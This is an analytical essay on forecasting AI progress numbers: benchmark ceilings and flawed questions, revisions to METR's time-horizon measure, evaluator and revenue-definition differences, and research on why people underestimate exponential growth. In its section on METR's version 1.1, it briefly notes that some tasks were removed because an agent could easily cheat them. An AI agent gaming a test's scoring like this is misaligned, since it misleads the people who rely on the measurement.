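A straight line gives about 166 for September, three months ahead, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score. For 12 November, five months ahead, it gives 168.0, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. The actual score was 174, six points above the forecast and barely inside the range.

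Some of that gap may come from changes in the scale rather than the models. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old values shift. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later comparison. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But a shift of about one point can't account for a six-point miss.

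The record ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes this to a speed-up at OpenAI, which held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models kept improving at the same rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled. They have now caught up with OpenAI's models and are improving faster.

If that is right, a line through the records will tend to be too low. Suppose one laboratory has a score of 160 and gains 14 points a year, while another has 157 and gains 20. Extending the record line gives a forecast of 174 in a year, but the second laboratory takes the lead after six months and reaches 177. When each laboratory improves at its own steady rate, a change of leader can only make the record line steeper. A forecaster with enough data should extend each laboratory's line separately and use the highest forecast. However, each laboratory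 has usually released few models, and a slope fitted to three or four of them is very noisy.

### Faulty questions

An S-curve needs a ceiling, and the usual choice of 100% may be too high because a model can lose points on faulty questions even when it answers them correctly. Stanford AI Lab describes three kinds of faulty question: ambiguous questions with only one accepted answer, questions with a wrong answer key, and questions whose grading program rejects correct answers, such as "$4.00" when the key has "4".

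FrontierMath had a surprising number of flawed problems for a benchmark written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

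If a third of the problems had been impossible to score on, the old ceiling would have been about 67%. A score of 41% would then have been 61% of the achievable maximum, so the benchmark would have been much closer to saturation than it looked. Near the ceiling, a forecaster who assumes a limit of 100% when it is really 90% will keep predicting gains that no model can make.

A forecast can allow for a ceiling c by dividing each score by c before taking the logit, then multiplying the forecast by c at the end. Finding c is difficult because it can be estimated from record scores only once they have flattened, so an independent check of the questions is far more useful. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI has started publishing such checks for other people's benchmarks.

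### Hard questions at the end

The last few questions may also be much harder than the rest. In Fogelson and colleagues' formula, halving the failure rate requires halving L, which takes about 90 times as much training compute with a standard estimate of α. If training compute doubles every nine months, the long-run rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite, one halving would take almost five years.

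The failure rate on FrontierMath fell from 59% to 6% in about nine months, more than three halvings. The corrections explain some of this drop, but far too little to make the five-year figure plausible. Better algorithms, training on reasoning and longer thinking time all reduce failures without more training compute. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% even on Tier 4, which has the hardest problems. A hard remainder is therefore worth allowing for, but FrontierMath gives little reason to make it the central forecast.

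Scores this high are also a poor measure of further progress. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so a model that scores 98% failed just one. A second failure would double the failure rate, lowering the score to 95% and the logit by 0.7. A perfect score has an infinite logit, which makes step 4 of the S-curve method impossible. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts before calculating the odds, but the result then depends heavily on the number of questions. It is better to fit the line to the earlier scores and give the last one little weight.

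### Laboratories that stop reporting a test

Once a test is saturated, a laboratory gains little by running it again, and published scores may stop changing for that reason alone. Laboratories can also leave out a test for other reasons. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. Saturation may not have been the reason.

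Some questions resolve to the highest published score. If the forecaster thinks it more likely than not that nobody will publish a higher one before the resolution date, the median forecast is the current highest score, even if the S-curve predicts that models will do better. When that score is 98%, the S-curve's prediction can be at most two points higher. When it is 70% and the main laboratories are moving to a newer test, the gap could be 20 points or more, so it is worth checking whether their latest announcements still include the benchmark before fitting a curve.

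## What if the number is measured differently by the time it is checked?

A forecasting question resolves to a published figure, which can change even when the AI systems it describes don't. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 without any change to the model. The increase was 0.63 doublings, equivalent to 83 days of progress at METR's estimated growth rate since 2023. In the four-part split of a forecast's error, such changes belong to the measurement part, and a forecaster can't remove them by understanding AI progress better.

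### A new version of the measure

GPT-5's figure rose because METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR published both the old and new horizons for seven models.

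| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

The weakest models' measured horizons fell and the stronger models' rose, which stretched the scale and raised the measured growth rate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated the stretch by fitting a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven AI systems. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same factor. Costa found a slope of 1.206, so each doubling on the old scale is about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Someone who correctly predicted eightfold growth (three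 doublings) on the old scale would see about twelvefold growth on the new one.

That estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the eightfold growth could become anything from 8.4-fold to 18-fold. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems measured both ways. But METR's own trends agree with the estimate fairly well. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth 26% faster.

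METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests. On the old tasks, this alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's result from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the software, and most of it to the new tasks and chance variation between runs.

In November 2026 METR changed the tasks again. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended ones. A forecast that extends the January series is therefore on a different scale from a figure measured with the November version, and Costa's slope doesn't apply to this second change. The best estimate of the shift at the top of the scale would be the ratio of the two horizons for a strong model that METR has measured with both versions.

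Benchmarks with a ceiling have the same problem when a harder edition replaces an old one. Costa compared six models on the knowledge test MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 in logits, close to a constant shift, but 1.31 in percentage points. A forecaster converting scores between editions should therefore probably use logits, though with six models the true slope could easily differ from 1 by 15% or 20%.

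### Imprecision at the top of the scale

The interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost sixteen months of progress at METR's rate since 2023.

To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. It has few tasks longer than 12 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved many of the long ones at least some of the time, so METR had little evidence to rule out a much longer horizon. The human times for the longest tasks are also less reliable, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest.

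Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty only temporarily. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate under version 1.0 and 2.3 times under version 1.1. Three weeks after METR announced that improvement, it published a figure for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval whose upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

A forecaster shouldn't copy such an interval unchanged into a forecast of the published number. METR says its intervals describe how the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Part of that uncertainty cancels out of a forecast if the tasks stay the same, but much less cancels once METR replaces many of them.

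Two re-analyses from autumn 2026 suggest which parts of METR's results are most likely to change. METR calculates the human time for a task from successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings, which makes sense because the people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. The doubling time barely changed in any of ErnestScribbler's variations, but the switch to version 1.1 shortened it by a fifth. It therefore seems to depend more on the choice of tasks than on the human times.

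Nguyen and Fithian kept METR's 228 tasks but changed the statistical model. METR fits a separate success curve for each AI model and lets the steepness vary between curves. Giving all the curves the same steepness predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. METR's own researchers had already found an advantage in doing this, so METR has a good reason to change its method even if it never adds another task. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which comes from plotting the horizons against release dates and not from the statistical model.

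Corrections can change the trend as well as the level. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones (METR, 2026). The fix also slightly lowered the measured growth.

### Two evaluators, one model

OpenAI reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath for its o3 model, while Epoch AI's test gave 18.7%. The difference is 0.37 logits, or five to six weeks of progress at the 2025 pace. If a forecaster exactly predicted the rise in logits from 18.7% to 40.7% by the end of that year, but added it to OpenAI's 25%, the forecast would be 50%, nine points too high, purely because the starting value came from the wrong evaluator.

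Both scores can be correct. Costa treats a score as the joint result of the model, the benchmark version, the instructions and tools, the computing budget for each answer, and the judge. A laboratory trying to show what its model can do will tend to choose more generous settings than an outsider comparing many models on equal terms.

Even a single source can revise its figure after the resolution date. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60% for the end of 2025. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the outcome of 1.13 came from a Gemini 3 Pro result on only five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested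 them.

Time horizons have the opposite problem, because hardly any evaluators other than METR measure them. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's audit. A forecaster at least knows whose number will count, but can't use another group's measurements to check whether METR's tasks are unusually easy or hard for AI.

### A changed definition of revenue

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. The following month, Axios put it $20 billion lower in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Axios's sources said the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. When a customer buys access to a model through another company's cloud service, this method counts everything the customer pays, while the narrower method leaves out the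 partner's share.

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) relayed a figure of about $50 billion for the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. A reader who compared this with September's $70 billion figure would conclude that revenue had fallen by 29%.

The change in definition shifts the figure by 0.49 doublings, and it causes a larger error when it also affects the growth rate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. We assume that figure uses the narrow definition and count 21 months from then to the end of September 2026.

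| Figure for September 2026 | Doubling time since 2024 | Forecast one year later |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, narrow definition | 6.6 months | $176 billion |
| $70 billion, broad definition | 5.7 months | $300 billion |

The second row mixes the two definitions, so it starts too high and grows too fast, and its forecast is 70% above the first.

A total for several companies needs even more care. If a question about OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doesn't mention partner sales, its author may add a narrow figure to a broad one.

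### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. Naam reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, at 80% success. That is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon for Google, which would be about 9 minutes.

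Some of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If both comparisons use the same internal figures, the choice of model accounts for two of the seven doublings between 12 minutes and 26.7 hours. Even the matched comparison relies on converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. METR's own 80% figure from May is 3 hours 6 minutes, about 15 times the 12-minute figure.

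Naam takes the Google figure from a model card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, and the OpenAI figure from *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November. That report covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, including their working time, the code they change and the experiments they run. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, because succeeding at some long tasks with a person in charge is much easier than succeeding at 80% of them alone.

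Another finding from OpenAI supports the direction of Naam's argument. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents must therefore have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help, whatever their overall success rate. If only tasks completed without help count, their 50% horizon was below eight hours, while METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. The finding is weak evidence of the size of the gap, since the six months included older models and some of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

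The main reply to Naam is that the two kinds of horizon are measured on different tasks. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project would finish sooner, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which is more than a factor of 33 (about one and a half orders of magnitude). In a July note on AI research, METR (2026) adds that agents might solve many "textbook" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading laboratories use.

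Naam's list of critics' objections also includes impossible tasks, which would shorten the measured 80% horizon. Suppose nobody could complete a fraction q of the tasks, whatever their length. An agent would then have to succeed on 0.8/(1 − q) of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, whose 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, the 80% horizon shrinks as follows.

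| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.3 |
| 15% | 94% | 5.5 |
| 19% | 99% | 40 |

If 20% of requests were broken or hopeless, the horizon would be zero, however good the agent was. So a modest share of such requests could produce most of Naam's gap, although nobody has shown that OpenAI's or Google's tasks include that many. Real work does contain such requests, which is part of Naam's point.

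Naam therefore has a good case against using METR's trend to predict what agents will do unaided in a laboratory, but not for lowering a forecast of the number METR will publish. However, a question about "the 80% time horizon" that doesn't name a source could resolve to twelve minutes or to several hours.

### Forecasting the published figure

A forecaster has to predict the number that the named source will publish, even if a better measurement exists. Someone who accepts ErnestScribbler's argument about failed attempts may believe that METR's horizons are a third too low. That belief should raise their forecast of METR's number only if METR is likely to change its method accordingly before the question resolves.

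For the same reason, the forecast should start from the source's own latest figure, in the version it currently uses. If the source has re-estimated its older results, the growth rate should come from the new series too. If the question doesn't say whether later corrections count, the forecaster should ask, because the answer can matter a lot, as in the OSWorld case.

The range also has to allow for revisions. For the five models in METR's comparison from 2025, the typical change between versions, measured as a root mean square, was 0.35 doublings. If revisions are independent of the other errors, the squares add up:

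total spread² = ordinary spread² + revision spread².

The table combines this 0.35 with the ordinary spread from Farmer and Lafond's formula for METR's series.

| Forecast gap | Ordinary spread, in doublings | Spread if the version changes |
|---|---|---|
| 41 days | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 73 days | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 1 year | 1.58 | 1.62 |

A new METR version widens a six-week forecast by a quarter and a one-year forecast by only 2%. METR has introduced a new version about every ten months, in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, so another change within six weeks is unlikely, but a question that resolves in a year will probably use a version that doesn't exist yet. The next revision could well be larger, because the sample is only five models and all five moved upward.

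A possible change of definition needs different treatment because it gives the outcome two separate likely values. Suppose OpenAI's revenue will be close to $60 billion by the narrow definition and $84 billion by the broad one, with a 70% chance that the question uses the narrow one. The weighted average, $67 billion, would be wrong under either definition. The median stays close to $60 billion, and the range should reach past $84 billion.

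## Why do people forecast too little growth?

People who estimate fast growth by intuition usually guess far too low, even when they can see the figures. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would reach after five more years. This series grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants guessed less than half the correct value.

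The guesses followed a simple pattern. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people extended it as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb),

where β is the share of the growth that they took into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. According to Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw a graph. With α at 1, someone who saw the numbers would guess about 400, which is 5.8 doublings too low. Someone who saw the graph would guess about 180, barely above the last value.

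One objection is that the participants didn't know the rule behind the numbers, and many curves pass through the same five points. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* by showing 128 psychology students the same rise from 3 to 148 with three, five or seven points. If the students had been fitting the simplest polynomial, their forecasts should have risen with more points, but they fell. Where steady growth gives about 8,100, the fitted results were roughly 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as points are added. A chart that shows every model release may therefore make progress look slower than a chart with one point a year.

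Economists later found the same error in household finance. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to intuitively treat exponential functions as straight lines. It uses American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might call that 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

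Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences. Citing the same research, Levy and Tasoff (2015) add in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that these households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to income. Such survey data make it less likely that the bias exists only in laboratory puzzles, though they can't prove that it caused the borrowing.

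In March 2020, when American COVID-19 cases were doubling every three days, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans online to guess the total number of cases on each of the past five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) found that the average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

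### Three explanations for the same low forecast

Suppose a time horizon has risen from 2.5 hours to 5 in four months and will keep doubling at that pace, reaching 40 hours a year from now. A forecaster could forecast a much lower number in at least three ways.

The first reason is that people treat growth as additive. The horizon gained 2.5 hours in four months, so they expect it to gain 7.5 hours in a year and reach 12.5. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) found that most participants in an experiment on retirement saving expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. The straight-line guesses that Lammers and colleagues collected also fit this explanation. Those guesses were about days that had already passed, so participants couldn't have been allowing for a future slowdown.

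But additive thinking can't explain everything. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, the steepest of which lost about two-thirds of its value every year. Subtracting the last year's drop again would make the next value in that series negative. The students' forecasts were mostly too high but stayed positive, so the students were at least partly thinking in ratios.

The second explanation is anchoring. Forecasters start from the last known value and adjust upward, but stop too soon. Critcher and Rosenzweig (2022), in *Attractors*, describe a version in which people stop at the first number that seems plausible. Their experiments suggest that irrelevant details can affect what seems plausible. When 318 students judged which of two air fares was about to change more, they tended to pick the one whose next labelled gridline was further away on its chart.

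The third reason is trend damping, which means forecasting less growth than the past trend implies. Growth in nature and business often starts fast and slows as resources run out or a market fills up, so a forecaster may expect any steep trend to weaken.

All three explanations predict a forecast that is too low for a rapidly doubling quantity. They make different predictions for straight lines.

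| Explanation | Forecast for a steep straight line | Forecast for a nearly flat rising line |
|---|---|---|
| Additive growth | About right | About right |
| Anchoring on the last value | Too low | Slightly too low |
| Expecting a typical amount of growth | Too low | Too high |

In one experiment in *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013), 243 paid participants (after excluding outliers) saw charts of a company's past sales and forecast the next eight values. Their forecasts were too low for the steepest lines and too high for the shallowest. An earlier experiment with 662 people found the same pattern for curved trends. Anchoring can't fully explain these errors, because it can't produce a forecast that overshoots the trend.

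Both experiments had a possible flaw. People gave higher forecasts for the same line when they had also seen steeper lines, so they might just have been drifting towards the average of the session. Harvey and Reimers therefore showed each of 1,265 new participants a single series. People still forecast too little growth for steep trends and, to a lesser degree, too much for shallow ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned from experience how fast things usually grow, and pull their forecasts towards that rate.

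These experiments don't show that people damp trends on purpose, since damping out of habit would give the same results. They also used slow growth by the standards of AI. The steepest curve rose by only 34%, or 0.4 doublings, over the eight values participants had to forecast. Additive thinking and anchoring may therefore still matter a lot when a quantity doubles several times. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, which suggests that the pull towards typical growth is not always strong.

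People often forecast less growth than the trend implies, and Harvey and Reimers found that they do this more when the data are noisier. Time horizons are noisy and grow much faster than almost anything else people forecast, so intuitive forecasts of them will probably fall well below the trend.

### Why damping works on ordinary data

Gardner and McKenzie turned damping into a statistical method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). Their damped-trend method estimates the current level L of a series and its current trend T per period, giving recent data the most weight. It then shrinks the trend by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, in every future period:

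forecast h periods ahead = L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T.

When the damping parameter φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line, and when φ is 0, it stays at the current level. For values in between, the forecast levels off after adding φ/(1 − φ) periods of growth at the current rate, which is nine periods when φ is 0.9. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) interprets the same ratio as the average time before a trend changes.

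The method has done very well in the M-competitions, where the last-value forecast also proved hard to beat. On the first competition's 1,001 series, it was more accurate than extending a straight line, particularly at long range, and a comparison on the third competition's 3,003 series confirmed this. Gardner knows of only one method that has beaten it in a published comparison, which extends just half the slope of a fitted line. When Gardner and McKenzie estimated φ from the third competition's data, they found some damping for 84% of the series and a strong undamped trend for only about 12%.

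Gardner cites Stephen Schnaars's review of 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Most of the forecasts were too high, and the largest errors came from extending accelerating growth. But predicting sales of a new product is different from extending a long measured series. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts extended measured costs without damping and showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead.

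The error from needless damping depends on how fast the series grows. The table shows twelve-month forecasts for two series that start at 100, with damping applied each month on the logarithmic scale. One series grows by 3% a year and the other doubles every four months, and neither rate changes over the twelve months.

| Monthly damping factor | Forecast, 3% a year | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Error on the fast series, in doublings |
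|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 103.0 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 102.6 | 622 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 102.2 | 454 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 101.6 | 306 | 1.39 |

A factor of 0.9 keeps only about six and a half months of growth out of twelve. On the slow series, the error is only 1.4%, which hardly anyone would notice. On the fast series, the outcome is 2.6 times the forecast, and the forecast would never rise above 476, however far ahead the forecaster looked.

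Applying the method to the original numbers instead of their logarithms adds a second error, because the trend is then a fixed amount per month. The fast series gained about 16 in its last month, so the forecast with a factor of 0.9 is only 203, two doublings too low. Someone who expects growth to add a fixed amount each month, and also expects it to fade, makes both errors.

The damped-trend method doesn't require heavy damping. If a series has a strong trend and little noise, the fitted damping parameter φ will be close to 1, where 1 means no damping. Gardner acknowledges that the method may still forecast too little growth for strongly trending series. The bigger risk is that forecasters will apply the amount of damping that suits sales figures to AI out of habit.

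Gardner's interpretation of φ gives a rough way to choose a better value. The faster growth in time horizons began around the start of 2024, about 35 months ago. If it lasts another 35 months on average, as Lindy's law suggests, φ is 35/36, or 0.97 a month. That value lowers a one-year forecast by about half a doubling. Even that reduction may be too large, because it assumes that growth stops completely when the current trend ends.

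### Charts and tables

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and people extend straight lines fairly well. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, forecasts from logarithmic charts were close to correct and much better than those from ordinary charts. At 36% and above, the logarithmic chart clearly outperformed only an ordinary chart whose vertical axis ran far above the data, which made the early growth look flat.

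Logarithmic charts cause other mistakes. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) tested 99 students in Vilnius with charts of three countries' COVID-19 cases. Using the logarithmic chart, 96% correctly identified which of two countries the third would come to resemble, compared with 60% using the ordinary one. But only 42% read a single value correctly from the logarithmic chart, compared with 86% from the ordinary one. Students' numerical forecasts were too low with the ordinary chart and too high with the logarithmic one. The article also cites an experiment by Romano and colleagues in which a logarithmic scale made prediction harder.

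Explaining the chart can help as much as changing it. After a two-slide lesson on the ordinary chart, the computer science students raised their average forecast from 414 to 615, close to the correct answer of 640. The language students' average rose less, from 282 to 406.

A table may be better than either chart. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, ran three experiments with 1,565 people in total. People who saw case numbers in a table made more accurate forecasts than people who saw a line graph, although the graph group felt more confident. This agrees with the results from the 1970s, when people accounted for more of the growth if they saw numbers rather than graphs.

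Another approach is to forecast the inverse of the series, which falls as the quantity grows. Timmers and Wagenaar found that the typical student took 54% to 65% of the growth rate into account when a series was falling, compared with about 20% when it was rising, and the best quarter of students were about right. The laboratories' annualized revenue can be restated as the number of days they need to take in $1 billion, which was 57 at the end of 2024 and 12 a year later. At the same pace, it would be two and a half days at the end of 2026, which most people will probably find easier to believe than the equivalent $144 billion a year.

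### Doubling times, steps and dates

How a question states the growth rate also makes a large difference. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 Swiss students outside science and engineering that a country had 974 cases of a disease, and asked them not to use calculators. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Half of each group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and half estimated how long cases would take to reach a million. The correct answers are about a million cases and 30 days.

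| Growth stated as | Median number of cases | Guessed too few cases | Median time to a million | Guessed too long a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

Stating the doubling time reduced the median error from six doublings to two, but two-thirds of the students still guessed too low. The students' answer of 15,000 also supports the additive explanation, because adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day gives about 8,600, which is much closer to their answer than the correct figure of a million is.

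Breaking the forecast into steps can help, but only if people know the growth rate. In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues told all the participants that cases doubled every three days, then asked for a forecast 15 days ahead. Participants who first estimated the number at three-day intervals gave final answers 2.7 times as high as those given by participants who answered in one step. Year-by-year forecasts hadn't helped in the 1970s experiments, because people had to estimate the growth rate themselves and repeated the same underestimate at every step. A forecaster should therefore choose a doubling time first, then count the doublings up to the resolution date.

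Warnings have had mixed results. A short text from Lammers and colleagues, which explained the usual mistake and gave the doubling time, partly corrected people's perception of recent growth. But in the Swiss experiment, more than 80% of the students who estimated case numbers thought that other people would guess too low, and most of them guessed too low themselves. Calculators can prevent arithmetic errors, but not errors from choosing the wrong formula. People also overestimate their own accuracy, and *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that participants did so strongly even when good answers were rewarded.

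Asking when a quantity will reach a given level produced the best results in the Swiss experiment, where the median answer was exactly right with either wording. One reason is that a date is less sensitive to mistakes. If a quantity doubles every four months, an error of one doubling changes the number by a factor of two but the date by only four months. The share of students who guessed too long a time counts errors in only one direction, so it is a poor measure of how many were accurate.

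The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggest that asking for a date instead of a value isn't enough to prevent low forecasts. The experts' date for an eight-hour time horizon implied even slower growth than their number for the end of 2026. The Swiss students knew the doubling time and only had to apply it, but the panel had to judge how long the growth would last, and asking for a date doesn't help with that.

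## How have published forecasts of AI numbers fared?

Forecasters have published dated predictions of AI scores since at least 2021, and the first results resembled those of the laboratory experiments. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviews forecasts he had commissioned two years earlier from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Hypermind forecast a score of 12.7% for June 2022 on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. The record was about 7% until that summer, when Google's Minerva model raised it to 50.3%. In logits, the forecast was 1.9 too low, and a last-value forecast would have been 2.6 too low. A trend line would hardly have helped, because almost all of the rise came in one step.

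In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly less than he expected, at the 41st percentile of his range. The record on the knowledge test MMLU was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, but GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% fell far outside their range. Their median forecast in July had been 72.5%. A participant suspects that Hypermind's chart of current values led less informed forecasters to guess lower, which would be an example of what psychologists call anchoring.

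For part of his forecast, Steinhardt listed the possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated the gain from each. His estimates added up to about 14 points, four or five fewer than the actual rise. He had expected only some of the improvements to work out, but most did, and he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The list alone would have given a forecast of about 64%. He also looked at the overall trend, which presumably raised his median.

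### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a much larger set of forecasts. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a reading test with long texts.

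| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. Multiplying each group's probabilities as if they were independent would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. It is fairer to count the outcomes as one large surprise, which the experts thought more likely than the superforecasters did.

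Some of the experts' advantage may have come from starting with a more recent score. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had just scored 50%, and he thinks the experts may have heard about it before making their forecasts. By the final stage, the experts' median for 2024 had reached 80%.

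The participants also expected the inputs to AI to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses their answers to derive how fast they expected spending on training runs to grow: 6% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 6% to 20% for experts. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in 6.6 years at 11% annual growth and in 2.4 years at 34%. Someone who expects spending to grow that slowly will also expect slower gains on benchmarks.

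Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that repeated the latest value and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and the median did not beat the trend algorithm.

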